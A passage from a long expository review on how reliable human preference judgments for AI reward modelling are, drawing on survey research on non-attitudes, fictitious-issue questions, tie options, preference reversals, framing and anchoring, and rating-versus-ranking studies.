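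A recent retest of chatbot comparisons happened to produce exactly that figure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like a chatbot to use what it has stored about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history and personal details. For each query, they compared the same model's answers with and without those details, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

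Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called that answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

Someone who believes in non-attitudes can turn the 68% into an estimate of how many there are. Leave ties aside for the moment, and let a be the share of answers that match and g the share that are coin flips. Firm answers always match and coin flips match half the time, so:

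a = (1 − g) + g/2, and therefore g = 2(1 − a)

With a at 0.68, g is 0.64. Nearly two-thirds of the judgments would be worthless.

The man with eight considerations against two shows that this doesn't follow. If all the annotators had an 80:20 preference on every comparison, they too would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, without ever guessing. A developer who discarded two-thirds of the data as non-attitudes would then be throwing away real preferences, but one who kept every answer on the assumption that they all reflect preferences might be training on noise.

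A third rating would not show what produced the answers, just as it would not for the two hypothetical annotators who each matched on about 80 items in 100. With two options, three answers either all agree, so all three pairs match, or split two to one, so only one pair matches. If u is the share of items with three identical answers, the average agreement between pairs is therefore u + (1 − u)/3. When that average is 0.68, u is 0.52, whatever produced the answers.

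With four ratings there are three possible patterns, and the predictions separate:

| Pattern over four ratings | 64% coin flips, the rest fixed | Everyone has an 80:20 preference |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| Three to one | 32.0% | 43.5% |
| Two to two | 24.0% | 15.4% |

The number of items needed to tell them apart depends on which pattern the researcher examines. The share of unanimous answers differs so little that a study would need about 2,300 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The share of even splits differs much more, so 150 to 175 items would be enough. A study of that size is feasible, but the estimate assumes that annotators' preferences are all equally strong. A realistic mixture of strong and weak preferences would make the difference harder to detect.

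The calculation for the 2026 retest also has to allow for ties. All 75 comparisons began as a preference for one answer, so a participant who chose "about the same" the second time counted as disagreeing. Ties made up 148 of the 821 judgments (18%) that the researchers kept from the main study. Someone who guessed, and chose ties at that rate, would match an earlier preference only about 41% of the time. This lowers the share of guesses under the coin-flip account from 64% to about 54%. Counting ties as disagreement also affects slight preferences most, because a small change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as much as a complete reversal.

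The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the data would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 57% to 77%, and they are not fully independent because the same ten people made them. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" is in the expected direction, but with 46 and 29 comparisons it could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" judgments for testing their reward model.

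That model predicted 72.8% of people's choices, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as approaching the 73.9% retest figure. On the coin-flip account, the model has little room to improve, because even a perfect model would get only the firm answers and half of the coin flips right, or 73.9% in total. But if people have weak preferences of about 85:15, which produce nearly the same agreement rate, a model that always named the favoured answer would be right about 85% of the time. The retest can't show which account is true, so it can't show how much the reward model could still improve.

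The same difficulty weakens Converse's best result. On his typical question, 65% of people kept to the same side. If the question is treated as having two options, his model implies that 70% of people were guessing. Those who switched sides between the first two interviews would match their second answer half the time in the third, and those who had not switched would match it 73% of the time. Both figures would be unchanged if everyone instead had a steady leaning and chose the side they favored about 77% of the time. A person with a steady leaning who switches is as likely to have gone from A to B as from B to A, so among switchers the second answer does not show which way the person leans.

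The near-zero correlation among switchers is therefore good evidence against lasting changes of mind, but it does not show that the switchers had no opinions. Converse's scale had five positions, so the parallel with two options is not exact. He conceded in a footnote that preferences of every strength, from evenly balanced to certain, would also fit the data on his other questions. On the electric power question, he argued correctly that intermediate strengths were not needed to explain the answers, but three interviews could hardly have ruled them out.

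### Ten sessions instead of two

Repeating a question more times shows how strongly each person leans toward one answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers use questions of this kind when they want an AI system to reflect people's moral views. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, and in the larger of the two experiments they appeared twice per session.

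The researchers designed three of the six cases to be easy and the other three to be controversial. In one controversial case, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 20 years and had one. But B had waited seven years for a kidney, while A had waited five, and B could work 30 hours a week afterwards, compared with 10 for A. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

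In the larger experiment, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people. They measured stability as the percentage of times a person made their more frequent choice in a given case, so someone who chose A eight times in ten scored 80%. Average stability was 99.0 to 99.6% in the easy cases and 85.8 to 87.9% in the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people made the same choice every time in all six cases.

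These stability percentages are higher than agreement rates would be. A person with 86% stability gives matching answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 76% of the time. The agreement rate for the whole group is closer to 80%, because many people never changed their answer and others changed it often. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% stability on average, because the tosses would usually produce a few more heads than tails or the reverse.

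The spread of individual scores is the most useful result for the dispute about non-attitudes. It shows that most participants who wavered had a clear leaning that they did not always follow, though a few may have been guessing. If everyone had either held a fixed view or answered at random, scores should have clustered at 100% and around 60%, with few in between. In each controversial case, 15 to 23 people scored 100%, but another 20 to 25 scored between 80 and 99%, which someone answering at random would rarely do. Only 8 or 9 scored below 70%. The published counts add up to 55 people per case, not 52, but an error of three would hardly affect this conclusion.

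Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The same people made almost no slips in the easy cases, and the researchers discarded every session with a failed attention check. In the controversial cases, people also took longer over choices that went against their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds in one case, compared with 9.1 seconds for their other choices.

Boerstler and colleagues found better support for the idea that people change their answers when the options seem nearly equal to them. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to factors such as years of life and waiting time. They then used these weights to calculate how strongly the participant favored one patient over the other. In the controversial cases, stronger estimated preferences went with more stable choices, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation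 may be somewhat inflated because the repeated choices were also used to estimate the weights. Still, a random utility model predicts this pattern, and guessing or a badly worded question would explain it less naturally.

Close calls are also the cases a model can learn the most from. If someone always gives the kidney to a patient who would gain 20 more years, that shows little about how the person weighs years of life against time on the waiting list. Only choices between nearly equal patients show at what point one outweighs the other, and those answers are the least reliable. A developer who threw out every unstable item would lose much of this information. The researchers also point out that some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case their varying answers would reflect a settled view.

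The experiment was small, and its participants were mostly Americans who had no stake in the outcome. Almost everyone can also find a value relevant to kidney allocation, even if they have never considered the question before. An annotator choosing between two explanations of tax law may have much less to draw on. The results are evidence against treating every unstable answer as a non-attitude, but they don't show that non-attitudes are rare in ordinary annotation.

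### Memory and real changes of mind

All of these calculations assume that each answer is independent of the one before. An annotator who recognises a question and copies the earlier answer makes the agreement rate too high. Suppose that participants in the three-day retest repeated 20% of their choices from memory. The other 80% would then have matched only 60% of the time, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 is 0.68. With two options, the estimated share of coin flips among those remaining choices would be 80%, rather than 64%. Some recognition seems likely, because the queries came from the participants' own conversations.

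Boerstler and colleagues tried to make repeated cases harder to recognize by swapping the patients between left and right and shuffling the order of their characteristics. But participants saw each of the six cases as many as 20 times, and some may well have worked out an answer early on and stuck to it. Repeating a question can therefore make answers stable, so that a preference someone constructed the first time and then remembered will pass the test for a genuine one.

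A real change of mind, by contrast, makes an annotator fail the retest. An annotator might think about a chatbot's refusal to take sides and decide it is fair after all, and this later answer may be the best-considered one in the dataset. Zaller and Feldman note that two interviews are not enough to tell such changes from random variation. They cite analyses of panels with three and five rounds, in which nearly all the instability in political answers turned out to be random.

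Varying the time between repetitions only partly separates random variation from real change. Random variation should produce the same agreement after a day as after a month, while real change should produce less agreement after the month. But memory should also produce less agreement after the month, because it inflates agreement after a day and has mostly faded a month later. A fall in agreement could therefore come from either real change or memory, but if agreement stays level, as it did between Converse's two-year and four-year comparisons, neither is likely to have much effect.

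The order of the answers can help show why they varied. Someone who chooses patient A in eight of ten sessions and patient B in the other two scores 80% on the stability measure, whatever the order. If both choices of B came in the last two sessions, the person probably changed their mind, whereas if they were scattered, the person probably wavered over a close call.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided. They trained a separate model on each session's answers and used it to predict that participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger experiment, the predictions of two models of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs on average. When the researchers replaced the participants with a fixed rule, predictions from models trained on different sessions matched on 88.6%. They took the difference as evidence that people changed how they decided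 between sessions.

Falling short of 88.6% is weaker evidence of drifting standards than it looks, because the fixed rule makes no errors and decides close calls consistently. A person who weighed the patients in the same way every day, but with some random variation, would also fall short. A fairer test would check whether models from sessions one day apart agree more than models from sessions ten days apart, as they would if people's standards had drifted.

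## Asking people with no basis for an opinion

Retest results can be disputed because nobody knows beforehand which respondents have an opinion. Researchers can remove that doubt by asking about something nobody can have an opinion about, such as a law that doesn't exist, and counting the people who take a side anyway.

The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published the best-known study of this kind in 1980. They invented a Public Affairs Act of 1975 and asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing it. Smith reports that 33% took a side. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions", according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short University of Cincinnati news item about his work. Also in 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, the Monetary Control Act and the Agricultural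 Trade Act, and between 26 and 31% gave an opinion.

These figures don't mean that a third of all survey answers are empty. They estimate how often a person with no opinion will answer anyway. If q is the share of people who have no opinion on a real question, f is the share of those people who answer it, and everybody else answers too, the share of recorded answers with no opinion behind them is:

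q·f / (q·f + 1 − q)

Suppose that 40% of people have no opinion. If the fraction of them who answer anyway, f, is 0.33, as in Cincinnati, 18% of the recorded answers come from people with no opinion. If annotators have to choose A or B before the next item appears, f is 1 and the figure rises to 40%. Even where people can decline, f is probably higher for a real topic than for an invented law, because a real topic offers more clues to a plausible answer.

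### Guesses with a direction

Many of the answers to planted questions were not random, although Converse supposed that people without an opinion answer at random. Some of Schuman and Presser's respondents apparently favoured the Monetary Control Act because they wanted to curb inflation and assumed the bill would do so. It dealt with bank regulation. Smith concludes that people often read a meaning into an unfamiliar title in this way and rarely confuse it with a real law. Other respondents apparently just picked an answer to hide their ignorance.

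Respondents can also rely on party loyalty to give the question a meaning. HuffPost's *Beware* describes a 2013 repeat of Bishop's question with the polling company YouGov. When told only that "some people" wanted to repeal the act, 15% of Americans gave an opinion, and the parties hardly differed. When told that President Obama wanted repeal, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When told that Republicans in Congress wanted it, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. Asked what the act was about, 64% of the whole sample were unsure, and the most common guess, a curb on lavish fundraisers, came from 11%.

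A British version had similar results. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reports that Labour voters split 12% to 11% on repeal when the question named no party. When told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10% of Labour voters were in favour and 24% against. When the politicians named were Labour, 19% were in favour and 4% against. The samples of each party's voters were small, but the changes were in the expected direction.

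Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, likewise reject the idea that people answer such questions by a "mental coin flip". They found that British people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on non-existent issues, especially when they were asked about their interest first. People who knew more about politics were less likely to do so, though this effect was weaker. Perhaps someone who has just claimed an interest in politics feels obliged to have a view. If so, opening an annotation task with questions about political interest could lead annotators to give more opinions without knowing any more about the issues.

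These answers carry information, though not about the law. A Republican who rejects Obama's imaginary repeal reveals something about their view of Obama. This is a problem for the classification, in which non-attitudes carry no signal and should fail a retest. Someone who thought the Monetary Control Act was a measure against inflation would probably make the same inference a month later. Their answer would pass the retest and count as a genuine preference, even though they had no view of the bill. Smith also expected such answers to be somewhat consistent over time and to correlate with people's other attitudes.

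The same thing could happen when an annotator who knows nothing about tax law compares two explanations of a deduction. The annotator might always choose the one with more citations, reasonably taking citations as a sign of care. That choice is a valid answer if the developer wanted to know which explanation inspires more confidence, but it's a guess if the developer wanted to know which is correct. A reward model fitted to many such guesses will learn to reward citations.

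However, a general attitude is sometimes enough to base an opinion on. Smith points out that a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage on principle without knowing what the current one is. Similarly, the annotator can object to a condescending explanation without knowing any tax law. Ignorance of a subject makes only some judgments about a reply worthless, so it matters which judgments the developer asks for.

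### Offering a way out

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, gave different groups different versions of questions about three invented issues. They concluded that people answer largely because of the pressure the wording creates and the way the interviewer handles a "don't know". Black and less educated respondents gave opinions more often. An item meant to measure willingness to admit ignorance hardly predicted who would answer.

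Reducing the pressure to answer works very well on invented laws. In one of Bishop's experiments, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share of people who gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act from 24% to 4%, according to HuffPost. If 40% of people lack an opinion, as in the earlier calculation, that would reduce the share of answers that are empty from about 14% to 3%. A no-opinion option also nearly removed the difference between educational groups. In *Educated Don't Knows*, Smith compared people who had not finished high school with people who had been to college. When the question added "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?", the gap between them was under two percentage points for the invented act and for both of the obscure bills.

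When nobody has a real opinion on a topic, offering a "no opinion" option can only improve the results. On a real topic, the option may also attract people who do have an opinion. The 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question didn't mention "don't know" as an answer, 4.7% gave it, compared with 22.4% when it was offered. Some of the additional "don't know" answers may have come from people with no political outlook, but others probably came from people who had one and found it easier not to give it.

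The psychologist Jon Krosnick gave an influential account of this second group in 1991. He argued that many people satisfice, meaning they give an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out their own. To form a judgment, a person has to understand the question, recall what bears on it and weigh what they recall. Someone who is bored or tired may stop at the first acceptable answer, and "no opinion" is nearly always acceptable. An annotator on the two-hundredth comparison of the day has good reason to do the same.

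Krosnick and colleagues tested the two explanations in 2002. If a "no opinion" option mainly removed empty answers, the remaining answers should have been better. They found no such improvement and concluded that the option may keep a survey from recording some meaningful opinions. Converse's interviews also suggest that the option does not improve the answers, since people's answers were unstable even though they could decline. These results are compatible with Bishop's because most people have something to draw on when asked about a real topic, but hardly anything when asked about an invented one.

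Some people also choose this option more often than others. *The Psychology of Public Opinion* cites a 1996 study by Jarvis and Petty, who found that people with a strong "need to evaluate" were much less likely to say they had no opinion on subjects such as abortion and the environment, and work by Krosnick and Milburn, who found that more educated Americans expressed more opinions on government policy. A developer who offered annotators a "cannot judge" button and discarded those answers would therefore give more influence to opinionated people, who don't necessarily judge better. Less educated annotators would probably drop out most often on difficult subjects, a problem Smith warned about in surveys.

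### What a tie can mean

When people compare AI answers, usually the only way to avoid picking one is to choose a tie, such as "about the same", and many forms don't offer a tie. Survey researchers have found that people who decline to take a side fall into at least two groups, which a single button would combine.

In the 1956 election study, people could say that they had no opinion or choose "not sure, it depends". Smith calculates that across the 15 questions, 61% of those who didn't take a side said they had no opinion and 34% chose "it depends". In 1960 the figures were 53% and 41%. People who had not finished high school were more than three times as likely as the college-educated to say they had no opinion, but slightly less likely to choose "it depends". Smith lists other reasons for not taking a side, including privacy, politeness and a wish to finish the interview quickly. An annotator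 might call two replies about gun control equal for any of these reasons.

A tie between two AI answers can also mean that both do the job. One annotator may find two goldfish poems equally charming, another may see that two replies give the same correct capital of France, and a third may choose a tie because they can't follow either of two explanations of tax law. Only the first two annotators are judging the answers equal. Even their ties don't show whether both answers were excellent or both terrible, so the developer might also ask whether each one is acceptable.

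Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, show how much disagreement ties can cause. Six of their colleagues compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and the researchers kept the judgments of the five who agreed most. These five called a tie on 23% of the items. In 63% of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had chosen an answer.

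That percentage is less striking than it seems, because annotators who clicked at random, with ties on 23% of items, would produce 54% of their disagreements in the same way. The five annotators' agreement scores are stronger evidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs averaged 0.68 when both chose a side, but agreement over all the judgments, on a similar measure, was only 0.47.

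Annotators may share a preference and still differ about when to call a tie. To represent this, one can add a threshold t to the Bradley-Terry model, so that an annotator chooses a side only if the difference they perceive is larger than t:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − t)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + t))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

If two annotators both value A over B by 1, the one with a threshold of 0.5 will call a tie about 20% of the time and the one with a threshold of 1.5 about 55% of the time. Their values are identical, but a developer who counted it as a full disagreement when one called a tie and the other made a choice would think they differed a good deal. Casu and colleagues counted such cases as half an agreement when they compared AI judges with the annotators, which seems sensible. They recorded the ties but "never asked why", so nobody can say how many of them meant that the annotator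 judged the two options equal.

In the same study, six AI judges returned 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts when their instructions offered only A or B. When judges instead scored each answer separately on the annotators' 120 pairs, they gave both answers the same score, which counted as a tie, in 22 to 42% of cases. The two sets of material differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large must come mostly from the response format. When the researchers repeated a comparison under identical conditions, the judges changed their verdicts most on pairs of nearly equal quality, and one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 116 of 438 repeats on one set of items. If people respond to a forced choice in the same way, some of the answers that fail a retest are ties that the annotator had no way to record.

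A developer could test how annotators use each option by randomly assigning them different forms. One form would offer only A and B, a second would add "about the same", and a third would add both "about the same" and "cannot judge". If annotators chose "cannot judge" mainly on subjects they knew nothing about, the option would be removing non-attitudes. If they chose it more often towards the end of a session, or on long replies whatever the subject, the option would be making it easier for them to satisfice.

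### Two identical answers

Developers can also plant comparisons with a known answer. The simplest is a catch item, which shows the annotator the same reply twice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used catch items in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5. Identical responses should score 5, and they did in 46 of 48 judgments, with the other two scoring 4.

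Although the annotators passed these items, they changed 19 of 72 ratings when they saw ordinary pairs again in reverse order, never by more than one point. Inattention is a poor explanation, because the same people rarely made mistakes when the two responses were identical. The changes more likely came from close decisions between neighbouring points on the scale.

Qiu and colleagues asked about similarity, which has a correct answer when the texts are identical. In a preference task, an identical pair has a correct answer only if the form allows ties. Without a tie option, even a careful annotator has to pick a side at random or by habit, so the choices can show a bias towards the left or right but not whether the annotator was paying attention. With a tie option, someone who clicks at random and chooses it 23% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing three catch items in a row.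 Someone who always clicks "about the same" will pass every time, so the developer also needs some pairs in which one reply is plainly broken.

Catch items test whether people are reading, but an attentive annotator may still have no basis for an opinion. A closer equivalent of the Public Affairs Act would be to show annotators two summaries without the source document and ask which is more accurate. If the summaries are equally plausible, "cannot judge" is the only defensible answer. The share of annotators who choose a summary anyway would estimate f for this kind of work, and if most of them chose the longer one, the developer would also learn that they were guessing by length. The developer should give other annotators the same pair with the document, because anyone who answers "cannot judge" when they can check the source is probably avoiding the work.

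## Changing the wording, order or format

A planted question works because researchers know nobody has an opinion on it. For ordinary questions, they can keep the substance fixed and change the way they ask, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues propose to detect constructed preferences. Psychologists have run such tests for more than fifty years. Among the best-known results, covered in Slovic's review, is that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

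### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, where the bets were not played for money, 173 students chose a bet from each of six such pairs, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

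Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time.

Indifference doesn't explain this, because the students rated the strength of each preference and gave equally high ratings whether or not they later reversed it. Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Suppose that a share p of the students' true preferences favour the safer bet, and that students sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If these slips are independent, the results determine p:

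p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

Here a is the share of cases in which people chose the safer bet and also priced it higher, b the share in which they chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, c the share in which they chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher, and d the share in which they chose the riskier bet and also priced it higher. In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so p(1 − p) comes to 0.29. Because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, no rate of random slips fits the data.

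Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people process the bets differently in the two tasks. When pricing, they start from the amount they could win and reduce it too little to allow for the odds. They have no such starting point when choosing. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this, since the size of the possible win affected only prices and the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

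In a third experiment, 14 students received careful instructions and played the bets for real money. When they chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time. The experimenter then interviewed 11 of them and tried to talk them out of these reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter explained how to exploit them, by selling them the riskier bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safer one they preferred, and buying that back cheaply. The last two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected their true feelings. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

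The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were at fault. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and participants' distrust of psychologists. They designed new experiments to rule out as many of these as they could, but the reversals persisted.

Slovic's 1995 review attributes such results to two tendencies. People give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, so dollar amounts count for more when they set a price. When people choose, they tend to pick the option that is better on the feature they consider most important. An annotator might therefore choose between two replies on accuracy alone, yet give tone and length some weight when rating each reply separately.

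### Lives saved and lives lost

In a 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman changed only the wording of a task, whereas a preference reversal involves two different tasks. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

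Each person saw only one version, so nobody gave inconsistent answers. But assuming the two groups were alike, at least half the people would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

This inference holds only if the two versions mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the effect disappeared in his experiments when the text said exactly 200. Someone who reads the phrase as "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer the certain option in the first version.

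A developer who rewords an annotation question has the same problem. An annotator could reasonably choose the list of facts about public speaking when asked "Which reply is more helpful?" and the kind reply when asked "Which reply would you rather get?", even though the questions look interchangeable. The doubt also applies to reworded requests, such as those in PluriHarms, if the new wording makes a request sound more or less serious.

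### Does practice uncover a preference?

Plott later interpreted these results differently. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. On this view, their first answers are impulsive, and they become more consistent as they see what their choices lead to. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied how incentives, repetition, feedback and markets affected reversals. According to Collins and James (2015), Grether and Cox made reversals less common.

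In a market, someone who pays too much for a bet loses money and can see why. Annotators rarely learn whether the reply they chose helped the person who asked. Any feedback they do get is probably about how well they follow the developer's guidelines or agree with other annotators, so practice may teach them the developer's preferences instead of helping them discover their own.

More consistent answers after practice would also fit the view that practice creates preferences, since people can remember a preference they constructed earlier. A better test would have some annotators practise by choosing between replies and others by rating them, then have everyone do both. Both groups should end up ranking the replies the same way if practice uncovers existing preferences, but if practice creates them, the rankings should still differ depending on how each group practised.

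In 2008, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson accepted that people construct many choices but argued that they also have inherent preferences, sometimes for things they have yet to try. For example, a person may dislike a new food at first taste, regardless of how anyone describes it. Simonson thought that research on construction had neglected such preferences by concentrating on how the task affects a choice.

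In Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments, the two bets in each pair had nearly the same average value, which left plenty of room for the task to affect the result. Few people would prefer a 1% chance of $4 to a 99% chance of it, whatever the format. Likewise, an annotator who wavers between two good replies about gun control may never waver between a good reply and an insult. The experiments show that the method of asking can decide a close choice, but not how many of an annotator's choices are close.

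### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in 2003 that answers can be consistent without reflecting a preference people already had. They asked business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. Students with digits above the median offered 57 to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Yet almost all the students offered more for the better of two wines, and more for a keyboard than for a trackball.

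In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues played people an unpleasant noise, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. The 50-cent group later demanded more money to listen. Both groups asked for more money to hear a longer noise. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because an arbitrary first price sets the overall level of people's answers, while the differences between the answers remain orderly.

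Replications have had mixed results. In 2010, Oscar Bergman and colleagues again found an effect on what people would pay for consumer goods, though it was weaker among people who did better on a test of cognitive ability. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. So an irrelevant number may influence prices much less than the original study suggested.

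Even a modest effect would weaken the consistency tests, because answers could pass them and still depend on which reply an annotator happened to see first. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the answers. Suppose one annotator begins with an excellent reply and another with a poor one, and the second then rates everything 20 points higher. If the first rates two replies 60 and 40, the second rates them 80 and 60. Both prefer the same reply by the same margin, so a reward model trained on the differences between ratings is unaffected. But if a developer labels a request harmful when its rating exceeds 50, two annotators with the same 20-point gap could rate it 40 and 60, which would give it opposite labels.

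An early example could do more damage if it influenced how much warmth an annotator would give up for accuracy. That would change which reply the annotator preferred, and they might apply the same arbitrary trade-off consistently for the rest of the job.

### Ratings against rankings

Developers who turn ratings into comparisons assume that annotators would have picked the higher-rated reply if asked to choose. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of AI replies. Some crowdworkers rated each reply from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies and said which was better or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format. The results, as percentages of all pairs, were:

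| | Ranked equal | Ranked A better | Ranked B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Rated A higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Rated B higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs. Most of the other roughly 60%, which Bansal and colleagues emphasise, were a tie in one format and a win for one response in the other. The formats gave opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs. When both formats gave a winner, it was the same one about 66% of the time.

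Even this may exaggerate the effect of the format, because people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's ranking with the combined ranking of three others, giving half a point when only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring ratings against rankings in the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the format, because the ratings and the rankings each combine three judgments, which removes some noise. Still, much of the reported inconsistency may be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

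The study also can't show that anyone reversed a preference, because 13 people gave the ratings and a different 13 gave the rankings. To measure reversals, the same annotators would have to do both tasks and then repeat each one. If their ratings disagreed with their rankings more often than with their earlier ratings, the extra disagreement would be due to the format.

Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their judgments. In one case, those who ranked the replies chose the denser one and found the other dull, whereas those who rated them gave the denser one a lower score. In the abstract, Bansal and colleagues report the opposite tendency, that denser replies get higher ratings, so it is unclear which qualities each format favours.

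The format also affected how well a trained system appeared to do. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both from an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people ranked the chosen replies against those of a reference model, the ranking-trained system's win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than the original model's, and the rating-trained system's was 5.3 points higher. When people rated the replies instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the ranking-trained system and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format may therefore see a larger advantage than they would if they evaluated in another format.

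### Questions that ask for different things

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) changed the question while keeping people's goals fixed. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They had learned the exact scoring: the vehicle lost a point for each move and gained 50 for reaching its destination. They could judge a route by the points it had collected so far, or by how close its moves came to the best possible moves. A vehicle that stops to collect coins may do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

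The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people. The question about outcomes moved choices slightly towards points collected. The question about decision-making had no significant effect.

Training people worked better. Those who learned to calculate one of the measures, ten in each group, followed it much more closely in their choices. Other participants had the same training and then moved to a new game with different scoring, where only training in the simpler measure, points collected, still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation tired people out. Their statistical tests count each choice separately, but each group's choices came from only nine or ten people, so the results are less certain than the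 significance levels suggest.

Someone with completely settled views should answer these two questions differently, so a changed answer is no sign of a constructed preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing one, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. Participants asked "Which path do you prefer?" have to decide for themselves which comparison to make, and the developer won't know which one they chose. The same is true of an annotator who compares a lucky guess with a careful answer that turned out to be wrong.

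Annotators' beliefs about the system can also change their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, and much worse if it doesn't. Two people who weigh speed and safety the same way will disagree about which road is better if one trusts the car and the other doesn't.

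To test this, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. People who had watched the crash favoured caution more than those who had watched the good driving. If one person is picked at random from each of these groups, the one who saw the crash will have the more cautious average answer about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

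The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers analysed 138 of their 259 participants and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. If the effect is real, it is reasonable, because participants knew that their answers would help to improve the car, and a car that crashes needs to learn caution. A framing test would flag their answers as unstable even though their values had not changed. A developer who wants comparable answers should tell all annotators the same things about what the system can do.

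### Choices swapped without notice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) covers people, AI judges and mislabelled training data. The part on people uses a more deceptive method of asking, adapted from an experiment on choice blindness in which people chose one of two faces and the experimenter secretly handed them the other. In the original study, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and readily explained choices they had not made.

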